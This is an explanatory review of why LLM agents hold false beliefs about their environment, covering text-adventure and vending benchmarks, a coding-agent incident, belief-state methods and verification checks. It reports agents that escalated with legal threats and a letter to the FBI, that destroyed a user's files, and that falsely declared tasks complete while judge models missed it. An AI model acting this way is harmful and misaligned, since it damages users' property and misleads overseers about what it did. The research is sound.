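*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. The models had no notes or other tools, but they could read the complete log of up to 500 steps, which sometimes exceeded 100,000 tokens. Summaries and lost text therefore could not explain forgotten or misremembered actions.

The models still misremembered what they had done. In *Zork I*, they believed they had dropped a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most had trouble getting back down a cliff they had climbed, although they only needed to reverse the directions in the log. Models also believed they had picked up items they hadn't. As the log grew, they became more likely to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. The Gemini report also describes this pattern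 in Pokémon.

Some of the false beliefs about items may have come from the test's restore feature. An agent could restore the game to any earlier step, but the log kept everything that restoring had undone. If an agent picked up a lamp at step 60 and then went back to step 50, it would later read that it had taken a lamp it no longer had. Restoring still improved the progress of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 10 percentage points after 500 steps.

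The scores are weaker evidence about memory than the examples are, because much of the difficulty lay in solving the puzzles. The best model, GPT-5, got 37.8% of the way through the games on average and finished none. With the official hint booklets in its prompt, it got 70.0% of the way and finished five, even though the booklets made the prompt longer. Another 300 steps raised its progress to only 41.2% without hints and 74.7% with them.

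Newer models are better at such games, though the evidence is patchy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on an average of five text benchmarks, one of which uses text adventures. In June 2026, the blogger derekjames reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that recent models all failed a small homemade game, even though the software stored a map and let them check their inventory. Claude Opus 5 later became the first to solve it, according to *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*. The game has only ten rooms, so this is slight evidence, but the earlier failures suggest that a better record isn't always enough.

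### Orders that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to run, with $500 to start and a daily fee of $2. The agent ordered goods from suppliers by email and told a second agent when to stock the machine. It could read the last 30,000 tokens of its log and keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and one person tried the task once. The table shows results for some of the models. Its figures are averages over each model's five runs, except in the worst-run column.

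| | Final net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day the window filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The bad runs usually went wrong in the same way. A supplier's email gave an order's expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told a second agent to stock them, but they only came later in the day. The second agent reported an error. The first then invented a reason for the error and acted on it, when it could have waited or checked the inventory again.

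In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, this led to a series of false beliefs. The agent blamed the missing goods on a system failure. It also misread the rules, thinking that ten days without sales would end the business, when only ten days of unpaid fees would. It announced that it had closed the business, which it had no way of doing. The $2 fee continued, which was good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent had already ruled that out. It concluded that someone was stealing from a closed account and wrote to the FBI.

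Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before an order had arrived, and decided that the supplier had kept its money. It sent increasingly extreme legal threats, and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a long stall when it noticed that a delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to stock the machine.

These agents had read when an order should arrive and treated this as a report that it had arrived. They could make this mistake without forgetting anything.

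Backlund and Petersson argue more generally that lost memory doesn't explain the failures. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the context window filled and the day sales stopped. But without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation rises to about 0.81. The higher figure doesn't prove that forgetting was to blame, because a model that does less each day will take more days both to fill its window and to use up its 2,000 messages.

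The individual runs and the tests of different window sizes are better evidence for their view. Haiku usually stopped selling weeks before its window was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows.

The models in this test are now old. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on a harder version with 20 machines, a shared warehouse and a charge for every restocking visit. Four did worse than a rule-based stock-control program. An agent could do badly on this version by planning poorly or by misjudging its stock, so the result doesn't show that agents still make the old mistake about deliveries.

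### The folder that did not exist

In July 2025, Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs commands on the user's own computer, apparently made a similar mistake and destroyed a user's files. According to the technology news site Slashdot, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. Gupta then couldn't find the folder.

The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page summarises Gupta's report. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent misinterpreted the result and continued as though the folder existed. Its move commands then overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to undo the damage reportedly failed.

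This outcome fits the way move commands often work. If a folder called "project" exists, moving a file to "project" puts the file inside it. If there is no such folder, the command may instead rename the file "project". The next file is then also renamed "project" and replaces the first. After ten moves, only the tenth file is left.

There is little evidence about the cause. It comes from Gupta's account and the agent's own explanation, which was only that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently". A model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards without knowing what happened. The AI Incident Database lists one news report of the incident. In these accounts, the agent was wrong about the folder, but they don't establish whether it ignored an error message or never received one.

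### Comparing the agent's picture with the true state

These cases show agents going wrong at particular moments. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, a September 2026 paper for a conference the following year, try to measure the error at every step. From the log of a run, they reconstruct the state of the world that the agent's behaviour implies. They then compare it with the true state, taken from sources such as a simulator or a database. The error at a given step is

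e = √(Σₖ wₖ dₖ²)

where dₖ is the difference between the implied and true values of component k, and wₖ is the weight of that component. The weights add up to 1. There are up to seven components, including the agent's beliefs about the environment, its progress and its plan. Fidelity, F, is 1 − e.

Song and Cai also check whether each action is *locally valid*, meaning acceptable at that step. L is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and the *local-global gap* is L − F. If Gemini CLI's move commands counted as valid and its picture of the folders had a fidelity of 0.2, the gap would be 0.8. A monitor that checked only for rejected commands would not have detected the problem.

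The largest gap, 0.857, occurred in GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, at the steps where the agent drew an intermediate conclusion. In simulated airline customer service, the gaps were between 0.62 and 0.68. These figures probably overstate how often agents hold false beliefs. For GAIA, the reference state comes from the correct final answer, so an agent may score badly because it hasn't finished its research. The error also includes shortfalls in progress and planning. Song and Cai don't name the models they tested, which makes the figures hard to compare with others.

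A puzzle experiment gives some support to the idea that one false belief leads to others. The average divergence was 0.12 when the chain of dependent facts had one level, 1.9 when it had two, and about the same with up to eight.

Song and Cai interpret their results using three ideas from physics, though their data give these ideas little support. In *self-organised criticality*, small disturbances build up until one sets off an avalanche, as on a growing pile of sand. In *weak chaos*, small differences grow, but slowly. In *metastable* systems, a state lasts for a while before giving way to another.

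| Finding | Why it is weak support |
|---|---|
| Added stress predicted collapse almost perfectly (0.979, where 0.5 is guessing) | The experimenters added the stress. Stress that arose naturally scored 0.616, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well |
| The largest run of errors grew from 7 to 490 as tasks got longer | Its size can't exceed the number of steps, so longer tasks leave room for larger ones under any theory |
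| With two or more levels of dependence, a power law fitted the growth of errors better than an exponential in at least two-thirds of cases | The average difference in the fit score (AIC) was below 0.7, and statisticians usually treat anything below 2 as negligible |
| Agents in ALFWorld left wrong belief states with probability 0.97 | They left correct ones with probability 0.82, so neither kind held them for long |

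Song and Cai acknowledge most of these limits and conclude that the evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime. The evidence is stronger that errors in simulated retail customer service clustered more than independent mistakes would. A simple two-state model, in which an agent that is wrong tends to stay wrong for a while, explains part of this clustering without avalanches.

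Agents recovered from false beliefs faster in ALFWorld than in Pokémon, where they spent a long time searching for tea. ALFWorld's household tasks are short, so a false belief has less time to spread into an agent's summaries and goals.

### Why long software tasks can still succeed

Agents often finish long tasks, which they would rarely do if mistakes always built on one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

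A rough calculation shows what this requires. Suppose a task takes 1,000 actions, and each has an independent probability p of a mistake that ruins the whole task. The probability of success is then

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

For this to equal one half, p has to be about 0.07%, or one ruinous mistake in about 1,400 actions. Agents that routinely misplaced matchbooks or misjudged deliveries could not have reached so low a rate without correcting themselves. Current models must make far fewer mistakes or recover from most of them, and they probably do both.

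Agents can recover from forgetting unusually easily in software tasks. An agent that has forgotten whether it renamed a function can search the code, and one that isn't sure whether its repair worked can run the tests. The results of its work remain in the files even when a summary of them is wrong. In a text adventure, the agent has to walk back to a room to see what it left there. METR's result is therefore good evidence that agents can complete long tasks when they can reread the state of the world, but much weaker evidence that they could keep track of it from memory.

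Even in software, files don't record everything the agent did. They may not show which repairs it tried and abandoned, or whether it has already emailed a colleague about the problem. The agent depends on its log and notes for these facts. This may be why agents in CompAct-Bench repeated work after compaction, and why the web agents in AMBER repeated rejected actions more often when they rewrote their memory.

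Being able to check its environment also doesn't help an agent that considers a check unnecessary. The vending-machine agents had a tool for checking their stock, and Gemini CLI could have listed the folder's contents before moving anything into it. They went ahead because the vending-machine agents already believed the goods had arrived, and Gemini CLI already believed the folder existed.

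## Explicit belief states: making the agent write down what it takes to be true

Suppose one of the vending-machine agents had kept a table with a row for each order, and the row for the cola had read "expected today, not yet in stock". The agent might still have sent for the cola too early, but it would have had to overlook its own note to do so. Many researchers think that agents should keep a record of this kind, called an *explicit belief state*, and choose their actions from it. The argument goes roughly like this:

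1. To act well, an agent needs a current estimate of the world state.
2. A long history does not supply one.
3. People and software can inspect and correct a written estimate.
4. So an agent should keep a written estimate.

### Testing the premises

POMDP theory supports the claim that an agent needs an estimate of the world's state, because the best action depends on the past only through the belief state. But a model that worked out the estimate correctly in its activations at every turn wouldn't need to write it down. The estimate can also be small. For example, an agent holding a mug at an open fridge doesn't need to know where the lamp is.

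In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue for explicit beliefs but concede that an agent with the full history has access to everything a belief state contains, because the belief state is calculated from the history. They object that a language model reads the history as text, so it may act differently on two logs that justify exactly the same belief but differ in length, wording or the order of events. They planned to test agents that read a full log but couldn't afford to, so their experiments don't show how often this happens.

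*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026) provides better evidence. It tests agents on LOCA-Bench, a set of office tasks such as scheduling exams and checking invoices, with environment descriptions ranging from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Performance generally fell as the descriptions got longer, but the paper's own agent, which writes down its beliefs, stayed fairly steady from 96,000 tokens onward. At 256,000 tokens, it led the best alternative by 10.7 to 16.0 points, depending on the model. On the much shorter household tasks in ALFWorld, however, GLM-5.3 completed 93.3% of tasks using only the raw log. Whether the raw log is enough seems to depend on its length and on the model reading it.

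An agent can't find every mistake by rereading what it wrote, especially once it has discarded the log, as the false note about the locked shed showed. Likewise, in BeliefTrack's game about a hidden rule, an agent that kept only a list of surviving rules couldn't tell which eliminated rules to restore when the host corrected an earlier result.

In theory, a belief state keeps all the information that matters, but only if its probabilities allow for mistaken reports. In an unchanging world, once the POMDP calculation gives a possibility zero probability, no later observation can raise it. An agent that writes "ruled out" should therefore record the reason beside it, so that it can reconsider if the reason turns out to be wrong.

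The argument also depends on the agent acting on what it has written, because even an accurate belief state does little good if the agent doesn't use it. Mouseli and Moayedi's table of file locks was correct but prevented only some of the violations, and CUPMEM was much better at rejecting outdated premises than at making plans that fit the new facts.

### Summaries as belief states

Statler, an early version of the idea from 2023, kept a compact record of the facts relevant to a task and updated it as observations arrived, according to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*. *ABBEL* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which the record is the agent's only link to its past:

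1. The agent starts with a note that it has no beliefs yet.
2. The model reads its instructions and the current belief, and chooses an action.
3. The environment returns an observation.
4. The model reads the old belief, the action and the observation, and writes a new belief that replaces the old one.

Even the latest observation can affect the next action only through the written belief. In Wordle, one of the test games, the player guesses a hidden word and learns which of the guessed letters it contains. If the agent doesn't write down that the word has no E, it can't look back at the earlier guess to find out.

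MEM1, the running summary that seemed to help a trained agent in ScienceWorld, also merges new observations into a compact state and drops what seems irrelevant. Singh and colleagues found the opposite effect in TextWorld, where a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0% after training with MEM1 and 65.3% without any training. They were comparing it with their own method and may have tuned MEM1 less carefully, but the two results suggest that a summary's value depends heavily on the task and the training.

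All three methods record a single version of events, which loses the agent's uncertainty.

### Agent-BRACE: claims with a label for certainty

Singh and colleagues designed Agent-BRACE, published in May 2026, to keep that uncertainty. It splits the agent into two models that start out identical. The *belief model* reads the goal, the previous belief state and the new observation, and writes a list of separate claims. The *policy model* reads the goal, this list and the latest observation, and chooses an action. It is never given the full log, so its input stays about the same length throughout a game.

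The prompt tells the belief model to give every claim one of seven labels. The examples below apply them to a house with a garden.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The agent observed it this turn | The garden door in front of me is open |
| Almost certain | The agent observed it earlier, and nothing has contradicted it | The garden door is still open |
| Probable | The goal or a strong pattern implies it | The shed key is somewhere in the house |
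| Possible | The agent hasn't looked, but has some reason to believe it | The key is in the cellar |
| Unlikely | The agent searched nearby and found no support | The key is in the hall |
| Doubtful | Some evidence contradicts it | The shed is unlocked |
| Unknown | There is no evidence | What is in the attic |

A fact drops from "confirmed" to "almost certain" as soon as it is out of sight, which is a simple protection against stale beliefs. But the instructions don't lower it further as time passes, so it would still be "almost certain" after a hundred steps. In the POMDP calculation, confidence about the door that the agent never rechecked kept falling over time.

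The prompt also omits the agent's latest command. If a game's only response were "taken", as in Côté and colleagues' example of the key and the apple, the belief model couldn't identify which object the agent had picked up.

### How the two models learn

The belief model first learns the format from examples written by GPT-5.4 mini. Both models then practise on text games. The policy model earns 1 for completing the game and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward at each step is

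format × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success) ÷ 4

- *Tracking* is the share of new facts that the belief model recorded, multiplied by the share of its claims that aren't stale. If it records three of four new facts, and one of its ten claims contradicts the observation, it scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.
- *Correctness* is the share of claims that match the true state of the game, with half credit if the fact is right but the label is wrong.
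- *Diversity* measures how evenly the claims are spread across the seven labels.
- *Success* depends on whether the agent completed the game, with a discount for the number of steps.
- *Format* is zero if the belief state has the wrong structure, which cancels all the other rewards.

A larger language model judges tracking and correctness, and it needs the game's true state to judge correctness, so the method is hard to use outside a simulator. The reward for diversity is also questionable, because an agent that has explored a whole house has good reason to label nearly everything "confirmed" or "almost certain", but doing so would lower its reward.

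Singh and colleagues trained the agents only on Quest, a set of TextWorld games about finding and using objects. They then tested the agents on harder Quest games, treasure hunts in a maze and cooking from a recipe, with 200 games of each kind. The table shows the percentage of games each agent completed.

| Model | Method | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Trained to act from the log | 56.0 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
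| Qwen2.5-3B | Agent-BRACE | 78.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | No training | 61.5 | 65.0 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained to act from the log | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |

On average, Agent-BRACE beat the plain trained agent by 14.5 points with the 3-billion-parameter model and by 5.3 points with the 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, its closest rival was PABU, another trained method that tracks the agent's progress, which averaged 59.5%, 13.3 points behind Agent-BRACE. Some of Agent-BRACE's advantage over the plain agent may come from using two models instead of one.

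On Cooking, the larger Agent-BRACE did worse than the plain trained agent and no better than the untrained model. Three repeated runs gave nearly the same scores, so this wasn't due to chance. Removing the tracking and correctness rewards raised its Cooking score from 69.0% to 82.0% but lowered its Quest score from 88.0% to 72.0%. These rewards may have taught the belief model to record what matters in Quest at the expense of what matters in Cooking.

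### Do the labels help?

Singh and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their agent. The table gives average scores across the three kinds of game.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Belief model frozen, only the policy model trained | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Belief model frozen and writing a plain summary | 39.4 | 45.3 |

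The full method beat the plain summary by about 33 points, which the paper cites as evidence for the labels. But the model that wrote the summaries lacked joint training as well as labels, so the version with a frozen belief model is a fairer comparison. That version beat the summaries by about 12 points, and training the two models together added more than 20. Using seven labels instead of two added 4.5 points with the smaller model and 14.0 with the larger.

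The labels are only partly reliable. Singh and colleagues checked them by converting each one to a probability and calculating the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14, which is still slightly worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by assigning 50% to every claim, although they describe it as better than random guessing.

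The main problem is probably that the translation from labels to probabilities counts "unknown" as zero, although 54% to 68% of the claims with that label turned out to be true. Having no evidence for a claim is different from having good evidence against it, and a single scale can't easily express both. The top labels were much better, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" ones true according to the judge model.

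### PoS: a record with a checker

Luo and colleagues take a different approach in PoS, short for Progression of States, which they published in October 2026. It needs no training and works with large models through prompts. Its belief state has four parts:

- *The world state* consists of entities, their states and the relations between them. For example, the microwave (an entity) is closed (a state), and the mug is on the counter (a relation). Each state and relation carries a source and a confidence, along with any supporting evidence.
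- *The goal* might be to put a hot mug in the cabinet.
- *Knowledge gaps* are things the agent still has to find out, such as which cabinet is empty.
- *Achievement gaps* are things it still has to do, such as heating the mug.

The agent works on one gap at a time. After each action, it drafts an update to the record, and a checker called the Belief Sentinel looks for entries that conflict with each other or with the log. For instance, if the record lists the microwave as both open and closed, the agent can't tell whether to open it. The checker reports possible problems, and the agent decides how to revise its draft.

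Checking beliefs against each other can reveal that two entries about the microwave can't both be true, but not which one is false. If the microwave is listed as closed in every entry and someone has since opened it, the check won't find a conflict.

Comparing entries with the log is more useful. If done while the game's reply, "You don't have the key", was still available, it could have caught the false note that the shed was locked. At each step, the checker receives only the four most recent changes. A broader check runs every 8 steps on most tasks and every 32 on LOCA-Bench. The checker also runs on the same model as the agent and may share its mistaken beliefs, as the second copy of Gemini sometimes did in Pokémon.

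Kim and Hwang use ordinary code to prevent some conflicts. In the text adventure *Zork I*, their record has a single entry for the agent's location, so the agent can't be in two rooms at once. After each attempt at a subgoal, a language model adds less rigid information by answering questions about whether the attempt worked and what was surprising. This part of the record can still preserve bad guesses. In their example, the game returned an error when the agent tried to go north, and the model recorded a "possible dead end".

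### Belief trapping

PoS also watches for what Luo and colleagues call *belief trapping*, in which an agent keeps acting without making meaningful progress. It calculates three numbers over the last eight updates:

- P is the share of gaps open at the start of this period that stayed open throughout.
- S is the share of updates that recorded no progress.
- R measures how often the relevant part of the world state repeats.

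It calculates P separately for knowledge gaps and achievement gaps. The agent's *health* is

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

using whichever kind of gap has the higher P. PoS intervenes when H is 0.25 or lower. Suppose an agent is looking for a mug and closes none of its gaps, so P is 1. Six of its eight updates record no progress, so S is 0.75, and R is 0.5. Its health is then 0.25, and PoS steps in. If one more update had recorded progress, S would have been 0.625 and H 0.375, and PoS would have left the agent alone.

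The remedy depends on the pattern. If the record barely changes, PoS prompts the agent not to repeat the action that isn't working. If the agent keeps returning to earlier states, PoS prompts it to break the cycle. If the record changes in ways unrelated to the current gap, PoS directs the agent back to that gap. It also prompts the agent to get new evidence if a knowledge gap is blocking progress, or to change something in the world if an achievement gap is.

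In one case, an agent had to find out why a shop's inventory service was slow. It couldn't tell whether the delay came from the database or from the service's own processing, and further searches of the logs didn't help. PoS prompted it to stop repeating itself and look for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. After three more unproductive steps, the agent looked at processor activity, concluded that the fault was inside the service, and correctly diagnosed a shortage of memory.

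The name "belief trapping" is a little misleading, because an agent with a completely accurate record can still repeat itself without making progress. More trapping also doesn't always mean worse results. On RCA-100, a set of software failures to diagnose, PoS detected trapping in 74% of cases with the model Kimi-K3 and 53% with GLM-5.3, but Kimi-K3 diagnosed slightly more failures correctly.

### What PoS gains and what it costs

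Luo and colleagues compared PoS with the raw log and four other ways of managing an agent's context. RCA-100 contains 103 failures, and for each one the agent must name both the faulty component and the type of fault. ClinDiag has 604 medical cases in which the agent asks about a patient and then makes a diagnosis. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed or cases diagnosed correctly.

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
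|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Raw log | 62.7 | 43.6 | 24.3 | 38.9 |
| | Best alternative to PoS | 72.4 | 52.6 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| | PoS without the checker | 73.9 | 44.6 | 31.1 | 44.5 |
| | PoS | 88.8 | 56.4 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | Raw log | 81.3 | 69.7 | 36.9 | 49.2 |
| | Best alternative to PoS | 91.8 | 70.9 | 41.8 | 51.8 |
| | PoS without the checker | 91.8 | 67.4 | 48.5 | 54.5 |
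| | PoS | 94.0 | 74.3 | 51.5 | 54.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw log | 93.3 | 62.9 | 32.0 | 46.9 |
| | Best alternative to PoS | 95.5 | 65.9 | 40.8 | 46.9 |
| | PoS without the checker | 94.8 | 62.7 | 47.6 | 51.5 |
| | PoS | 97.0 | 70.9 | 49.5 | 52.2 |

PoS came first in all 12 comparisons. The paper's introduction reports the largest gains, relative to the best alternative's score, as 22.68% on ALFWorld and 37.89% on RCA-100. These are gains of 16.4 and 10.7 percentage points.

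With Qwen3.7-Plus, much of the improvement on ALFWorld came from tasks where the agent had to clean, heat or cool something. It completed 81.3% of these with PoS, compared with 42.7% with the raw log, which fits the idea that a written record helps most when an object's state changes. On RCA-100, the same model identified the type of fault more often with PoS (39.8% against 26.2%) but was no better at finding the faulty component.

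Writing beliefs down was not always enough. Without the checker, PoS did about as well as the raw log on LOCA-Bench, or slightly worse, but still did clearly better on RCA-100, where the agent has to weigh several explanations. Removing trapping detection and the recovery that follows also lowered every score, by 2.7 to 15.7 points. Luo and colleagues don't report results with both the checker and trapping detection removed, so the value of the written record alone is unknown.

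On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used 1.8 million tokens per case, just over five times as many as the raw-log agent, which used about 356,000. PoS used 281,000 tokens to choose actions, 697,000 to write beliefs and 822,000 to check them. Some of its gain could come from this extra computation, so a fairer comparison would give the raw-log agent the same number of tokens, perhaps by letting it make five attempts and choose the most common answer.

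A better record also cannot make up for missing knowledge. In many of the agent's wrong diagnoses in ClinDiag, it had received the right information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it.

### Exact probabilities

Chattopadhayay and Halder replace the model's own tracking of the world's state with the exact POMDP calculation. Their Belief-State Engine is a program that updates the probability of every possible state and shows the language model only the result, not the log.

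They tested it on a standard problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other costs 100. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the right door 85% of the time. After a single reading, opening the door that seems safe is worth on average

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

so the agent should listen again. After two readings that agree, the probability is 97% and opening the door is worth about 6.7 points.

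GPT-4o chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games when it had the exact probabilities, and in 32 both when it saw only the latest reading and when it kept its beliefs in ordinary prose. But the latter two agents opened a door on their first turn in every game, so the agent with written beliefs never had a second reading to record, and the games don't show how well it would have kept track. The result with the exact probabilities is also unstable, since a separate run succeeded in only 21 of 25 games.

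In a larger problem, the agent attacked a simulated network of six computers. Each computer was either vulnerable or not, so there were 64 possible states. The agent with beliefs in prose had the highest average return, but the returns didn't differ clearly. The engine also needs the POMDP's transition and observation functions in advance, which agents rarely have.

### What accurate beliefs are worth

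In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (September 2026), programmers write the belief store for each environment, which avoids the problem of learning beliefs. This makes it possible to study whether accurate beliefs help an agent at all.

The study compares the full store with a version that stores only what the agent has seen. If the agent looks up the mug's location before finding it, the memory-only version returns that the mug has not been observed yet, while the full version lists the places where it might still be. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B did consistently better with the full version on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

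Some of this advantage comes from the game's rules, which the belief store contains. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg that the game had placed in a garbage can. Without the store, it used up its actions searching places such as shelves and drawers, including some where the game never puts eggs. The store listed only the places where the rules allow an egg to be. A record based on the agent's own observations couldn't have ruled out the other places in advance.

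A further test gives cleaner evidence that probabilities are useful. The experimenters made objects much more likely to be in some locations than others and gave the program the correct odds. Agents that saw the odds found objects sooner than agents that saw the same locations in random order without the odds, but both groups had completed a similar number of tasks by the step limit.

### Separate records for the situation and the rules

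*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent's record of the current situation, such as "the door is locked", from its record of rules about how the environment works, such as "the blue key opens the door". The record of the situation starts afresh with each task, but the rules carry over, so a false rule could cause mistakes in many later tasks.

EvoBelief therefore tests a rule before using it. Each rule states what result an action will have under certain conditions. Because the surprising event that suggested the rule isn't sufficient evidence for it, the system waits for further support from different tasks and objects, and sometimes runs an experiment. Later counterexamples can narrow the rule or remove it.

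In one ALFWorld task, two agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 had to cool a mug. The agent without learned rules tried to cool it while standing at a countertop, got the reply "Nothing happens", and never completed the task. The other agent, EvoBelief, had learned from tasks with bread and lettuce that cooling works only at the open fridge. It went there first and finished in ten decisions.

Across 134 tasks, learned rules raised Haiku's success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% and GPT-5.4's from 44.8% to 76.1%. The advantage was smaller when every agent could also recall past transitions, with GPT-5.4 completing 76.9% of tasks using EvoBelief and 72.4% using the best rival method. Ordinary memory of earlier tasks can therefore provide much of the same information.

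Wang and colleagues also tested stale rules by changing which key opened a locked door in a grid world after 20 of 40 episodes, without telling the agent. In the easiest version, EvoBelief solved 83.3% of episodes before the change and 78.3% after it, while the agent without learned rules solved about half throughout. When the old key failed, EvoBelief discarded the rule and experimented until it found a new one. Actions have predictable results in these simple text worlds, so counting successes and failures works better there than it would where results vary by chance.

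### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Some results suggest that explicit belief states help stronger models less. Agent-BRACE's advantage over the plain trained agent was 14.5 points with the weaker model and 5.3 with the stronger one, and Estimate-Verify-Update helped small models much more than it helped DeepSeek V3.2. On ALFWorld, PoS led the best alternative by 16.4 points with Qwen3.7-Plus, but by 2.2 with Kimi-K3 and 1.5 with GLM-5.3.

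But a model that already completes nearly every task has little room to improve. GLM-5.3's 1.5-point gain on ALFWorld is two extra tasks out of 134. In the study with the hand-built belief stores, Sonnet 4.6 gained only a little on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where it was already close to the maximum score, but a lot on BabyAI, a harder grid world.

PoS's other results also fit this explanation. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 did much better than Qwen3.7-Plus from the raw log, but PoS's lead over the best alternative was about as large for them as for Qwen3.7-Plus.

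| Lead over the best alternative, in points | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 16.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| LOCA-Bench | 3.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| RCA-100 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| ClinDiag | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

So the gains seem to disappear on tasks that models have nearly mastered, but there is little evidence that they shrink on harder ones. The comparisons are also imperfect, because PoS's three models come from different companies and Agent-BRACE's two models differ in generation as well as size.

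A better test would use several models from one family, on tasks that none of them has nearly mastered, with the same token budget for every method. It would also include an agent that receives a correct belief state from the simulator, which would help show where the difficulty lies:

| Result with a strong model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A correct record helps, and so does the agent's own | Keeping track is still hard, and writing beliefs down helps |
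| A correct record helps, but the agent's own does not | The agent writes poor records |
| Neither helps, and the agent still fails | The difficulty lies in planning or acting |
| Neither helps, because the agent already succeeds from the log | The agent no longer needs a written record for this task |

The test should also vary the length of the tasks, because a model that needs no written record for a household task of fifty steps might still need one for a task of several thousand steps.

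## Verification: checking the world before acting

Suppose an agent that runs a small shop has these notes:

- The cola order arrived on Monday.
- I put all 40 cans on the shelf.
- The shelf is full.
- There is no need to order more this week.

All four notes are wrong, because the order never arrived and the shelf is empty. The agent could not discover this by comparing the notes, however many times it tried, because they are consistent and each supports the next. It could discover the mistake by checking the shelf once.

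*Verification* compares a belief with the environment, while a consistency check, such as the PoS checker's, compares beliefs with each other. A consistency check uses few resources because it needs no action in the world, but it can't find errors like the shop agent's.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | When the agent does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Looking again | Before relying on an old belief | Look at the shelf before deciding whether to order |
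| Reading back | After trying to change something | List the folder's contents after creating it |
| Testing preconditions | Just before an action | Confirm that the destination exists before moving files |
| Auditing | After the agent reports that a job is done | Have a second process count the cans |

The simplest form of verification is to look again. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends that agents treat anything they retrieve from memory as a hypothesis until they recheck it, and that memory searches rank a record lower the longer it has gone unchecked.

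Reading back could have revealed Gemini CLI's missing folder before any files moved. It also helps when an action works but appears to have failed. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that retries will pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes software that checks whether the intended result already exists and retries only if it doesn't. This improved reliability without changing the model.

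*Testing preconditions* often needs no language model. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested fixed programs that examine an agent's commands and file edits before they take effect. Checking that a command was well formed and that the program it called existed caught half of the errors and never rejected a correct command. A version that also refused when unsure caught 95.8% of the errors, with a false-positive rate of 7.0%. For edits, a similar policy let through one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. Such checks can't establish that the agent has chosen the right action, because a command to delete the wrong file may still be well formed.

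*Auditing* is useful because agents' own reports of success are unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents reported success when the system's state contradicted them at rates from 13% to 89%, depending on the model. Language models that judged the agents' work didn't reliably catch these false reports. On AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate simulated apps, the best judge scored 0.54, where guessing would score 0.5. Agents there read a lot of information, changed nothing and declared the task complete, and the judges took the long series of actions as a sign of success. *AJ-Bench* (2026) reports that judges are substantially more accurate when they can use tools to inspect the environment.

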